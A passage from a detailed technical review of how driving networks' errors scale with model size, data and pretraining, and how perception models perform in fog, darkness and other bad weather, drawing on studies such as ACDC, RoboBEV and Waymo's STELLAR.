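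Even these estimates are probably too optimistic. When the researchers fitted the curve only to the results for up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 2,593 hours would reach the error they had measured at 4,096 hours, and that 4,793 hours would reach the error measured at 8,192. Both predictions are around 40% too low.

To test whether the network was too small, they replaced the image encoder with ResNet-50, which has 24.3 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. The larger network needed about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's error at 8,192 hours, or 63% fewer hours. For lane changes, it needed 78% fewer.

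### Why a fitted floor is not a physical one

The error floor of 0.543 seems to be mainly a limit of the smaller network rather than of the images. Both of Nvidia's networks received the same images, so if the images had contained no more information, the larger network would have levelled off near the same error. Instead, it reached that error with less than half the data, and on the largest datasets its error was still falling faster than the smaller network's. Naumann and colleagues don't give a fitted floor for the larger network, so we can't tell from their study how much lower it would be.

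The fitted floor for the smaller network also changed as the researchers added data. With only the five smallest datasets, up to 256 hours, the best fit had a floor of zero. Adding the 512-hour dataset raised it to 0.79 metres, and it rose to 0.81 metres with eight datasets and roughly 0.85 metres with all ten. A limit set by the images wouldn't depend on how many datasets the researchers had tried.

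*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the French car-parts supplier Valeo, has since provided much clearer evidence. The researchers trained networks to generate a short driving video from its first frame. This is a different task from driving, but all the networks learned from the same front-camera recordings, and the researchers fitted a separate curve for each network size. During training, a computer adds random noise to a video clip, and the error measures how badly the network estimates the correction needed to remove that noise.

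| Parameters | Measured error | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| 3.8 million | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| 135 million | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 9 billion | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The errors were measured after each network had processed 10 million clips, or 12 million for the largest. The network with 3.8 million parameters had a lower error than the fitted floor of the one with 1.6 million. This would be impossible if the floor were a property of the videos. The same happens in the next two rows, and the largest network's error roughly matched the floor of the one with 1.1 billion parameters.

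A physical floor depends only on the task and on what the inputs contain, while a fitted floor also depends on the size and design of the network, the training data, the training method and the type of curve. If a larger network gets below a fitted floor, that floor isn't physical, but failing to get below it doesn't prove that it is. To show that the information is missing from the inputs, researchers need a calculation from the physics of the image, like the one for the pedestrian in fog, or an experiment that changes the sensor.

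The Valeo results also show that the benefit of extra compute depends on how it is used. Training the same network for longer soon stopped helping. The researchers estimated that after 15 million clips, further training could reduce the error of their 9-billion-parameter network by less than 0.004. Increasing the network's size continued to help, though slowly. A 700-fold increase in the number of parameters roughly halved the estimated minimum error. Larger networks also need enough data. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), a study of predicting how traffic moves, doubling the number of parameters beyond a certain size improved accuracy by only 2%, and there were signs that the network had begun to memorise its examples.

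### A scaling study of perception itself

In May 2026, Waymo researchers published *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and others, 2026), which studies the step their colleagues had left out: detecting objects from camera, lidar and radar data. The researchers trained networks with between 25 and 483 million parameters on 50 million examples from 169,000 hours of driving, some of it in bad weather.

The error fell as the networks and datasets grew, but with diminishing returns. The researchers then trained three of the networks further on Waymo's much smaller public dataset and tested them with a version of average precision that also accounts for an object's heading. The score for pedestrians was 46.2% with 25 million parameters, 66.8% with 96 million and 75.1% with 483 million. Larger networks are therefore better at perception, at least in the mix of conditions that this dataset covers.

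However, the study provides little evidence about cameras in particular. Almost all the extra parameters went into the part of the network that processes the combined sensor data, while the camera encoder stayed the same size. Adding cameras also raised the average score only slightly, from 74.9% for a network that used only lidar in the last stage of training to 75.7%. The scores might have been very different without lidar to make up for what the cameras missed.

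Li and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from more data partly to the labels, the correct answers that a network learns from. People labelled only a small part of the dataset, and a separate program labelled the rest using data from several sensors and from earlier and later frames. This could work very well in the dark, because if the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera barely recorded, the label can teach the network what such a faint figure looks like. But a pedestrian whom no sensor detected gets no label. The researchers also left out labels with a confidence below 30%, which probably removed some of the people who were hardest to see. Extra compute can't make up for missing labels, and a network trained without them may even learn that a faint figure in the mist is not a pedestrian.

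### From lower errors to better driving

A lower prediction error is useful only if the car also drives better. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether it does in closed loop, meaning that the network's own decisions determined what happened next. They briefly trained each network further to turn it into a planner, then ran it in 30-second simulated scenarios, where it chose a new plan ten times a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute grew, much as prediction error did.

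Naumann and colleagues at Nvidia had a less encouraging result when they tested their networks on two simulated motorway routes with hardly any traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. Networks trained on more data drove further before leaving the drivable area, but only up to 256 hours of training data. Beyond that, the average distance stayed at about one kilometre, although the prediction error continued to fall. A larger planning module did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. The researchers partly blame imitation, because careful human drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road and so give a network few examples of how to get back.

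It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that they changed only the scale of a simple network, whereas many studies that found no link between prediction error and driving performance had compared quite different models. Differences between the simulators may also have contributed. Waymo's gave the network lists of objects, which are much the same in a simulation as on the road, while Nvidia's had to produce artificial camera images. If artificial images already make tests less reliable on an empty motorway, tests in simulated fog may be even less reliable.

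Even with perfect input, a network that drives better on average may still detect danger too late. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of networks that received the positions of surrounding vehicles instead of images. One learned to copy human drivers, and another learned by trial and error in a simulator. The copying network improved with more data, but only slightly after about 20,000 recorded scenes.

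The researchers trained a simple program, called a linear probe, to predict from the network's internal numbers where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They compared it with one that used only the raw input. If the first probe did better, the network had computed information about the vehicle's future that wasn't easy to read from the input. With more training data, the networks became better at ignoring vehicles that would stay far away, but they didn't reliably single out the nearby vehicles that were about to come closer.

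In simulated collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second before impact. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, even with full braking. In fog, this late reaction adds to the time when the other vehicle isn't visible.

Removing all other vehicles from the simulation made the networks leave the road more often, although it should have made driving easier. The networks had apparently learned to use other traffic to locate the road. More training data reduced this problem. In poor visibility, failing to detect surrounding cars could make the planner worse at steering as well as at avoiding those cars.

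But the researchers also found that better information usually affects the car's planned path. They changed the internal numbers that represented another vehicle's future position and checked whether the planned path changed in response. It did in 113 of 181 cases across three networks, and correcting a wrong prediction often produced a safer path. So if a better sensor or a better-trained perception network located a vehicle more accurately, the planner would probably use that information in many cases, but not all.

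### What an average curve says about fog

None of these studies plots a separate curve for darkness, fog, smoke or glare. The two Waymo studies split some of their results by type of road user, and the Nvidia study splits its results by manoeuvre. Naumann and colleagues left out rare and difficult cases because they would first have had to define those cases and label the recordings. A search that included studies from 2026 has so far found no scaling study of driving models that splits its results by weather or light.

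A curve of average error can't replace a curve for a single condition such as fog, because the average weights each condition by its share of the test set. Suppose that 99% of a test set is clear weather, with an error of 0.9 metres, and 1% is fog, with an error of 2 metres. The average is 0.911 metres. A larger training run then cuts the error in clear weather to 0.8 metres but increases it in fog to 3 metres. The average falls by almost 10%, to 0.822 metres, even though the error in fog has risen by half.

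The average error can also level off while the error in a rare condition is still falling steeply. Suppose that fog makes up 0.1% of Nvidia's largest dataset, or about eight hours, and that the error in fog follows the same curve as the average but depends only on the hours of fog, because clear-weather recordings don't help with it. At eight hours, more than half of the error in fog is still above the floor. Doubling the whole dataset would then cut the average error by only 1.6% but the error in fog by about an eighth. Adding only foggy recordings would achieve the same reduction in fog for far less money, and an earlier study cited by Jeon and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

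But the error in fog could equally have a much higher floor. If most of the pedestrians that matter are too far away to leave any usable trace in the image, the fog curve might already be flat after eight hours, and another eight hours, or even 8,000, would not help. Fog contributes so little to the average that the average curve would look almost the same in both cases.

The published results include several averages that hide rare cases. Turns make up about 5% of the Nvidia dataset, so they have little effect on the overall error. With 8,192 hours of data, the error was 1.731 metres in turns and 0.880 metres in ordinary lane keeping, but 0.912 metres overall. Adding side cameras, for a total of three cameras instead of one, hardly changed the overall error in tests on up to 1,024 hours of data. In the 512-hour dataset, however, the additional cameras reduced the error in turns and lane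 changes by 4 to 5%.

In a more extreme case from the Valeo study, Besnier and colleagues trained a network of 135 million parameters on only 55 of their 5,500 hours of footage, repeated about 200 times to make up for the missing hours. The average error rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They conclude that more recordings would bring this network little benefit, which is probably true of ordinary roads. But if 1% of the footage was foggy, the remaining 55 hours would contain about half an hour of fog, perhaps from a single morning. Losing the rest of the fog footage would barely change the average error.

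Position error is also a poor measure of whether a network has detected anything in its camera images. On a straight road at constant speed, a network can predict quite accurately where the car will be in three seconds from its current speed, even with the camera covered. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which networks scored well on standard tests using only the car's own motion. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past path from their network to make it rely more on the images, but they still gave it the current speed and acceleration. A network could therefore have a low position error in fog simply because nothing was hidden in the fog during the test.

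A more useful study would count how many pedestrians each network misses at a given distance and visibility, for several sizes of network and dataset. For darkness, even a simpler analysis would help. Naumann and colleagues had already noted the height of the sun for their recordings, so they could have sorted their existing test results by it and drawn a separate night-time curve.

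## How larger and more broadly pretrained vision models score in bad weather

Scaling studies of driving models average results across all weather, but many tests of perception networks score fog and darkness separately. These tests compare published networks that usually differ in design as well as size, so the effect of size is harder to isolate than in a scaling study. A larger network, or one with broader pretraining (an earlier stage of training on a large general collection of images), usually scores higher in clear weather. The separate scores help show whether its bad-weather performance catches up with its clear-weather performance or both simply improve together.

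### Two ways to measure robustness

Some researchers report the absolute score in the bad condition, such as 44% mIoU at night. Others report how much of the clear-weather score the network keeps:

share kept = score in the condition / score in clear weather

Suppose a small network scores 50% in clear weather and 30% at night, and a large one scores 80% and 44%. The large network is better at night, but it keeps only 55% of its clear-weather score, while the small one keeps 60%. A carmaker should still choose the large one, because missing a pedestrian at night is just as dangerous if the network would also have missed them by day.

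The share of its clear-weather score that a network keeps at night is more useful than the gap in percentage points for predicting what further scaling would do. If that share stayed at 55%, even a perfect score in clear weather would leave the night score at 55%. The gap can mislead because it can grow while the share rises. If a network improves from 40% by day and 20% at night to 80% and 50%, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, but the share kept rises from 50% to 62.5%.

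Both comparisons work only if the clear and bad-weather images show similar scenes. If the clear images come from another country or another camera, some of the difference in scores comes from that change rather than the weather.

### What people could not identify in ACDC

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) presents 4,006 labelled images of real roads, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The researchers drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, though they give no visibility distance for the fog. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used GPS to match each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place.

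Professional annotators labelled every image in two stages. They first looked at the bad-weather image alone and left blank any pixel they couldn't classify with certainty. Then they looked at the matching clear image and the original video, and filled in or corrected what they could. The pixels whose labels changed make up a mask for that image. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

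The annotators could identify 84.9% of all pixels from the image alone. They needed the clear image and the video to label another 7.5%, and they left the remaining 7.5% blank.

This is a rough measure of how much information the images had lost, and it could be wrong in either direction. The annotators had instructions to be cautious and worked with ordinary 8-bit images, so a network with the raw image might identify some pixels they left blank. But the masks probably underestimate how many pedestrians the weather hid. The clear image comes from a different drive, so it shows the same buildings but not the same people. If the annotators couldn't make out a pedestrian in the bad-weather video either, that pedestrian has no label, and a network loses no points for missing them.

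Sakaridis and colleagues also used the masks to estimate how much of a network's error falls on pixels that people couldn't identify. They changed the scoring so that a network gets credit for marking such a pixel as uncertain, then supplied the true mask in place of the network's own estimate. The table gives the results for DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, trained separately on each condition.

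| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, ordinary score | 68.7% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| All classes, with the true mask | 73.1% | 67.1% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| People, ordinary score | 53.5% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| People, with the true mask | 63.2% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |

Over all classes, the mask helps most at night. It cuts the gap between night and rain from 14.3 points to 7.9, so unidentifiable pixels account for almost half of that gap. But the largest areas that benefit are trees and sky, and the boundary between them in the dark hardly matters to a driver. At night, the mask raises the score for vegetation from 76.1% to 92.7% and for sky from 84.2% to 98.5%.

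For people, the mask instead adds more in fog (9.7 points) than at night (2.8 points). Two other networks gained about 9 points in fog and 3 at night. The annotators could evidently identify most of the labelled people in the dark images but had much more trouble in fog. All four networks that the researchers trained on ACDC also scored lower for people in fog than at night, although their average over all classes was higher in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that distant people are hard to label in fog because they are small and have lost contrast. This agrees with the formula for fog, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance.

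Even the score for people understates the problem at long range, because mIoU counts pixels. A pedestrian 10 metres away covers 100 times as many pixels as one 100 metres away. A network could miss every distant pedestrian in the fog and still score well by labelling the nearby ones correctly.

### Scores on ACDC from 2021 to 2026

Networks trained only in clear weather did very badly on ACDC. HRNet, one of the best networks at the time, was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from clear days. It scored 80.4% on Cityscapes but 35.3% on ACDC. After training on ACDC's 1,600 training images, it scored 75.0%. Training on this small amount of suitable data recovered about 40 of the 45 lost points without making the network larger. DeepLabv2, an older network, reached 55.3% after training on ACDC, higher than any network in the study without that training.

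When trained without labelled bad-weather images, newer networks with large-scale pretraining do much better than older ones. The table compares HRNet's results with those that *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports for REIN, a method for adapting large pretrained vision networks to a new task.

| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
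| HRNet, Cityscapes only | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| REIN, Cityscapes and clear ACDC images | 83.5% | 57.8% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| HRNet, all four ACDC conditions | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| REIN, ACDC images from all weather | 85.5% | 62.1% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

Between the two rows for clear-weather training, the error fell by 73% in fog but only by 47% at night. Pretraining doesn't account for all of the improvement, because REIN had also trained on clear images from ACDC's camera and region, and HRNet had not. The researchers also scored REIN on ACDC's validation set, which has about 100 images per condition, and HRNet on the test set, which has 500.

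REIN's own clear-weather score is a fairer baseline. Trained only on clear images, REIN scored 78.6% on clear ACDC images. It kept all of that score in fog and rain, 98% of it in snow and 74% at night. It scored higher in fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy images show easier streets. Adding labelled bad-weather images to the training raised the share kept at night to 79%, which still left a gap of almost 17 points between day and night.

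With training images from all conditions, REIN scored about 11 points higher than HRNet in fog but three points lower at night. The two networks were tested on different images, which could explain the difference at night, so this doesn't show that networks got worse. It also gives no sign that large-scale pretraining has solved night vision.

*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports a score of 72.9% across all of ACDC's conditions for a network trained on labelled Cityscapes images and adapted to those conditions. The best comparable method in 2021, which used an older network, scored 45.7%. However, *LiDSeg* (2026) describes a more efficient network that scored only 54.9 to 56.0% at night, less than HRNet, although it had trained on night images. It scored best in fog, which its developers attribute partly to earlier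 training on artificial fog.

*LiDSeg* also offers an explanation for the difference. Fog, rain and snow affect the red, green and blue parts of an image in much the same way, so a network can learn one correction for all three colours. *CoPT* (2025), another method for adapting networks to bad weather, notes that fog changes an object's appearance fairly evenly, while lamps at night light up some parts of it and hide others. A network therefore needs to learn many more appearances at night. If this is right, poor performance at night is partly a training problem. But neither explanation addresses the distant pedestrian in fog, whose contrast no correction can restore without amplifying the noise.

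### Artificial fog and darkness

Researchers can't photograph exactly the same traffic in both clear and bad weather, so some prefer to alter clear images artificially. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this for RoboBEV, a benchmark on which they tested 33 networks in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. Most of these networks combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings as seen from above. The researchers applied eight kinds of change, including fog and darkness, at three levels of severity each, to photographs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

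They measured detection with a score that combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, heading and speed. For each network, they divided the average score over the three levels by the score on the original images. The result is the share of the score kept, which here isn't affected by differences in location or traffic.

Darkness did far more harm than fog. The camera-only detection networks kept between 12% and 66% of their original scores in artificial darkness and between 55% and 93% in artificial fog. Networks that did better on the original images usually did better on the altered ones too, but they didn't necessarily keep a larger share of their scores. Sparse4D had the highest original score of these networks, 54.4%, compared with 42.2% for the older DETR3D. In fog, both scored about 39%. In darkness, Sparse4D fell behind, scoring 25.1% to DETR3D's 27.9%.

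BEVDet and BEVerse, which estimate each pixel's distance before building the map, kept no more than 37% in darkness. Xie and colleagues report that large errors in estimated distance tend to accompany the worst losses. Another network, SOLOFusion, did better with a longer history of frames, keeping 58% instead of 52% in darkness and 82% instead of 77% in fog.

However, the artificial fog lacks the most important property of real fog, which is that it obscures distant objects more than near ones. The researchers set the artificial fog's thickness and smoothness, and neither depends on an object's distance. In real fog with a visibility distance of 50 metres, a pedestrian keeps about 55% of their contrast at 10 metres but only 0.25% at 100 metres. An artificial haze that weakens both by the same amount removes too much contrast from the near pedestrian or far too little from the distant one,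 and probably both. The settings also don't control the photon noise from scattered light.

The artificial darkness has a similar weakness. A single factor sets how dark the image becomes. A darkened daytime photograph still shows a street lit by the sky, without headlight beams, pools of light under street lamps or flare from oncoming cars.

Xie and colleagues also chose severity levels that would not destroy performance completely. This is sensible for comparing networks, since a test that every network fails can't rank them. RoboBEV can therefore show how well a network copes with images that look unfamiliar, but it can't show where the error floor is because it leaves out conditions in which images no longer contain enough information.

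### Five detectors trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, then tested them on real-weather images from ACDC without further training. Three came from the YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single step. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then examines each one. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part.

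The scores are mAP over four classes (cars, buses, trucks and people), with a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half. At night, the detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather scores. In fog, three lost nothing, another lost 0.15%, and DETR lost 3%.

The overall score for fog overstates how well the detectors perform, because it counts the four classes equally even though the foggy images contain only 23 buses, compared with 238 people. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best scores, the bus score rose from 62.3% on clear days to 69.3% in fog. That rise and a smaller one for trucks more than offset a fall in the score for people from 63.9% to 57.3%. All five detectors scored lower on people in fog, by 9% to 13% relative to clear days.

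Mahin and colleagues don't state how dense the fog was, and they had labels only for objects that ACDC's annotators could identify. Most of those objects were probably close enough for the fog to have little effect on them, so the study doesn't show that fog is harmless.

Small numbers also distort the result for night. The night images contain just 22 trucks, and YOLO11m's truck score fell by 91%. Its score fell by 22% for cars and 35% for people, compared with 54% for the average of all classes. Some of this could be due to the change from American to Swiss roads, but the foggy images are also Swiss, and the detectors lost far less on those. (The results for rain need more caution, because the study lists 1,661 rainy images and ACDC has only 1,000.)

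At night, the detectors' main failure was missing people rather than making false detections. On clear days, YOLO11m found 55% of the people, and 75% of the people it reported were there. At night it found only 36%, but 74% of its reports were still correct. The confidence values of the YOLO detectors also remained accurate to within about two percentage points on average in every condition. This helps a planner that relies on those values, but the measure covers only reported objects, so it leaves out the 64% of people that YOLO11m missed at night.

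Much of this loss at night is probably recoverable. ACDC's annotators identified most of the labelled people in the dark images without help. After training on all four ACDC conditions, HRNet scored 72.1% for people at night, not far below its 75.2% in rain. These scores aren't directly comparable with the detectors' because HRNet labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, but they suggest that the images contain more information than the clear-weather detectors used.

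The ranking of models in the study also depends on the measure used. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score over the four conditions, 80% against 75% for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m had the higher average score in bad weather, 50.9% against 45.0%. DETR kept the smallest share, 69%, but it scored only 28% in clear weather, so its training may not have suited it. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

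### Network size against pretraining data

Most of these comparisons change a network's design, size and pretraining at the same time. YOLOv8 is the only design that Mahin and colleagues used in two sizes, and its medium version has roughly eight times as many parameters as its nano version. Xie and colleagues trained additional versions of BEVDet to change one thing at a time. They kept the input image size the same and replaced the 50-layer image encoder, ResNet-50, with the 101-layer ResNet-101, then added pretraining to the larger version. The share kept is in brackets.

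| Network | Clear | Night or artificial darkness | Real or artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 nano | 60.2% | 25.6% (42%) | 60.8% (101%) |
| YOLOv8 medium | 67.0% | 31.6% (47%) | 66.9% (100%) |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 11.0% (29%) | 24.6% (65%) |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | 38.8% | 11.2% (29%) | 24.9% (64%) |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101, pretrained | 37.8% | 13.9% (37%) | 20.7% (55%) |

Larger networks scored higher in every condition but did little to close the gap with clear weather. The deeper BEVDet kept the same share of its clear-weather score in darkness as the shallower one, and slightly less in fog. The medium YOLOv8 scored six points higher than the smaller one at night and nearly seven points higher in clear weather. Because night scores were lower to begin with, the share kept at night rose from 42% to 47%. Two sizes are far too few to establish a trend, but if every further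 eightfold increase in size added as much to that share, the network would need about 11 more increases to keep its full clear-weather score at night. It would then be more than eight billion times as large.

Suitable training images had a much greater effect. At the same model size, HRNet scored 20.6% at night when trained only on Cityscapes and 65.3% when trained on ACDC.

Pretraining improved BEVDet's score in artificial darkness by almost a quarter but reduced its score in artificial fog by about a sixth. Averaged over all eight kinds of change, the share of its score that BEVDet kept rose from 53% to 56%, though this average is misleading for a car in fog. Xie and colleagues conclude that pretraining has great potential to make networks more robust.

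This pretraining also did not add more varied images, because the image encoder came from FCOS3D, an earlier detector trained on nuScenes for an additional task. Two other networks in the benchmark, PolarFormer and SRCN3D, come closer to a test of broader data. Each has a version whose encoder was first trained to estimate distances on a separate collection of driving images. These versions kept a larger share of their score than the standard ones in artificial snow, but a slightly smaller share in fog and darkness. They also used a different type of encoder, VoVNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

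The belief that varied data matter more than size comes largely from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. Xie and colleagues cite studies in which CLIP performed significantly better on unfamiliar kinds of images than earlier networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also cite work showing that adjusting all of CLIP's parameters for a new task can improve its results on familiar images but make it less robust to unfamiliar ones. A carmaker that adapts such a network with mostly sunny recordings could therefore lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

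Newer results partly support the belief. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of networks that have to work in places and conditions missing from their training, reports significant progress from the switch to large pretrained networks. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) combines two such networks, one pretrained on images and the other on images with text. After training on Cityscapes, the combination beat earlier methods in ACDC's conditions, by 3.8 points in rain. But two networks together are also larger than one, so this result too doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

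Another comparison in *Mamba as a Bridge* suggests that a network's design can matter as much as its size or the breadth of its pretraining. The networks learned from artificial street scenes and then labeled real ones. Two methods built on the older ResNet-101 averaged 38.0% and 38.5%, and two built on DINOv2-L, a large and very broadly pretrained network from Meta, averaged 47.2% and 48.2%. IBAFormer, which uses a much smaller transformer pretrained on far fewer images, averaged 48.7%. The test doesn't separate bad weather from good, and another set of training images might produce a different order. Still, the result is a good reason not to attribute every gain of a newer network to the scale of its pretraining.

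Training on a wider range of bad conditions also seems to help. HRNet trained on all four ACDC conditions beat the versions trained on a single one, scoring 74.7% against 70.8% in fog and 65.3% against 63.2% at night. *LiDSeg* found the same pattern five years later. But the all-condition versions had four times as many training images, so some of the gain may have come from the number of images rather than their variety.

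### Depth models trained on 20 million images

Networks that estimate distance from a camera image give clearer evidence that pretraining data helps. Their accuracy matters in bad weather because misjudging a pedestrian's distance can be nearly as dangerous as missing the pedestrian. In RoboBEV, the average error of one such network, SurroundDepth, grew from 28% of the true distance in the original images to 32% in artificial fog and 35% in artificial darkness.

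Until recently, networks for estimating distance in metres hadn't improved steadily with more data. Ma and colleagues at Li Auto attribute this to the distance measurements used for training, which come from lidar, depth cameras and reconstructions from several photographs, each with different errors. They give a network an image and a random sample of the measured distances, covering about 1% of the pixels, and train it to work out the rest. The network also has to correct errors in the sample. They then train a second network to produce the same kind of result from the image alone.

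This allowed them to combine data from more than 10,000 types of camera. The larger training set also improved results on datasets that the network had not trained on. Because the gain came from adding data rather than from a new design for each task, it is better evidence for broad pretraining than most comparisons of published detectors.

The gain is less certain in thick fog. Ma and colleagues name severe weather among the causes of noisy and missing distance measurements, and a mask marks the pixels without a valid measurement. If a lidar records nothing beyond 40 metres in fog, images from that drive have no correct distances for anything further away. Computer-generated scenes have complete and exact distances, but they make up only a small part of the collection, and the researchers describe these scenes as limited in realism and variety. A larger collection of the same kind would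 add many more correct distances for faraway objects on clear roads than in fog.

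## Training data for rare weather and light

Recordings of ordinary driving contain bad weather only as often as it occurs. Naumann and colleagues at Nvidia chose their recordings to match real driving conditions, with 84% by day, 9% at night and 7% at twilight. The road was dry in 70%, wet in 25% and snowy or icy in 5%. They don't report a share for fog, smoke or glare.

Datasets of every size had this same mix, so footage of rare conditions grew only as fast as footage of common ones. Of the 8,192 hours in the largest dataset, about 410 show snow or ice. To double that, a company could record about 410 more hours on snowy or icy roads, or 8,192 more hours of ordinary driving, nearly 7,800 of which would show no snow or ice. If a condition makes up a share p of all driving, each extra hour of it takes 1/p hours of untargeted recording. That is about 11 hours for night, 20 for snow or ice,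 and 1,000 for fog that is present 0.1% of the time.

Hours of driving in the targeted conditions are also hard to collect. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), researchers drove 10,000 km through Germany and Scandinavia over two weeks in February and two weeks in December, and labelled every hundredth frame. Only about 1,000 of the labelled frames showed dense fog. At ten frames a second, that is less than three hours of dense fog in a month of winter driving. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) adds that fewer people and vehicles are out in fog, so each foggy frame contains fewer objects to learn from.

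### Training longer on the same hours

A company with plenty of compute but little footage of fog can train on that footage repeatedly, but the benefit shrinks after the first few passes. Those passes help because each adjustment to the network is small. Suppose the footage lasts eight hours and contains 50 pedestrians. After 20 passes, the network has repeatedly processed the same people at the same distances in the same fog. It can then reduce its training error mainly by memorising details that are no use on another road, such as the hedge beside one pedestrian. Developers can mirror or crop the images to vary each pass, but a mirrored pedestrian is still at the same distance in the same fog. One pass over eight new hours of fog takes no more compute than another pass over the old ones, and it might add 50 new pedestrians.

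Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, provide some evidence that extra passes over a small dataset cannot replace more recordings. They trained every network until further training no longer improved it. The networks with more recordings were still more accurate, and on the fitted curve each doubling of the data cut the average error by about 12%.

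### Adding rare manoeuvres

Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, also tested which recordings are worth adding to the training data. Their dataset has about 4 million short recordings, or 30,000 hours, from cars with seven cameras and a lidar. They sorted the recordings into 23 types of situation using navigation data, detected objects and the car's own movement. The networks learned to plan the next six seconds of driving by copying human drivers, and the error was the average distance between the planned path and the driver's actual path.

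For this test, the researchers used 2 million recordings and picked two types of situation in which the network did badly. Judging by the labels, these were changing lanes to leave for a side road and joining a highway from a side road. The researchers added examples of both and removed others to keep the total constant.

| Situation | Training examples | Average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
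| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | 10% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | 33% |
| Joining a highway | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | 17% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | 25% |

(The paper gives 22.8% for the last reduction, but its own errors work out to 25%. It also describes the increases as doubling and quadrupling, which is only roughly true.)

The largest group of added examples made up only about 1% of the training set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that targeted additions are more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset, but they did not test this directly by adding the same number of randomly chosen recordings. If the error in lane changes followed their fitted average curve, cutting it by 33% by enlarging the whole dataset would take roughly eight times as much data, or some 15 million more recordings, compared with about 17,000 for the targeted approach.

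These rare cases were manoeuvres rather than weather conditions. A lane change is fully visible to the sensors, so a network with enough examples can learn it. With enough examples, a network should also learn to detect many pedestrians at night, because the images still contain enough information, but not a pedestrian far beyond the visibility distance in fog. Fog is also harder to find in old recordings. A computer can find lane changes using a map and darkness using the time of day, but somebody has to recognise fog in the images or match the drive with weather reports.

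Another experiment in the study supports using large, untargeted datasets. Zheng and colleagues removed two situations from the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and queuing to turn. A network trained on 50,000 recordings did worse in these than in similar situations, but training on 2 million closed most of the gap. The researchers think the network combined highway driving with what it had learned about avoiding obstacles at low speed.

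A network might likewise learn to recognise pedestrians from clear days and learn about fog from empty roads, then recognise pedestrians in fog. But fog hides some of the visual details the network learned to recognise pedestrians by, whereas a higher speed doesn't hide an obstacle. So this is more likely to work in thin fog, or for people close to the car.

### A network for each density of fog

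In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) tested how much suitable training images help in fog. They took 8,100 training images from Waymo's public dataset and used the standard fog formula to make four foggy versions of each. The formula's coefficient β was 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 or 0.12 per metre, which gives visibility distances of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 metres. They trained the same detector, YOLOv12m, separately on the clear images and on each density of fog. The table shows each trained detector's recall, the share of labelled objects within 100 metres that it found.

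| Training images | Recall on clear images | Recall in very heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.3% | 7.6% |
| Light fog | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Moderate fog | 30.7% | 24.2% |
| Heavy fog | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Very heavy fog | 22.4% | 23.2% |

Training on very heavy fog tripled recall in such fog, from 7.6% to 23.2%. All five networks were the same size and made 100 passes through the same number of images, so the gain came from more suitable data rather than extra compute. Much of the failure of the network trained on clear images was therefore due to distribution shift.

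The better network still missed more than three quarters of the objects. Fog didn't cause all of these misses, because the clear-trained network also missed almost two thirds of the objects on clear images. That network's recall was 28.7 percentage points lower in fog than in clear weather, and suitable training recovered 15.6 of those points, or a little over half.

Some of the remaining loss is probably permanent. If the images had the usual 256 brightness steps, then in the densest fog setting a completely black object more than about 52 metres away would have the same pixel value as the white fog around it. The test counted objects up to 100 metres away, so some of them would not have been visible in the image at all.

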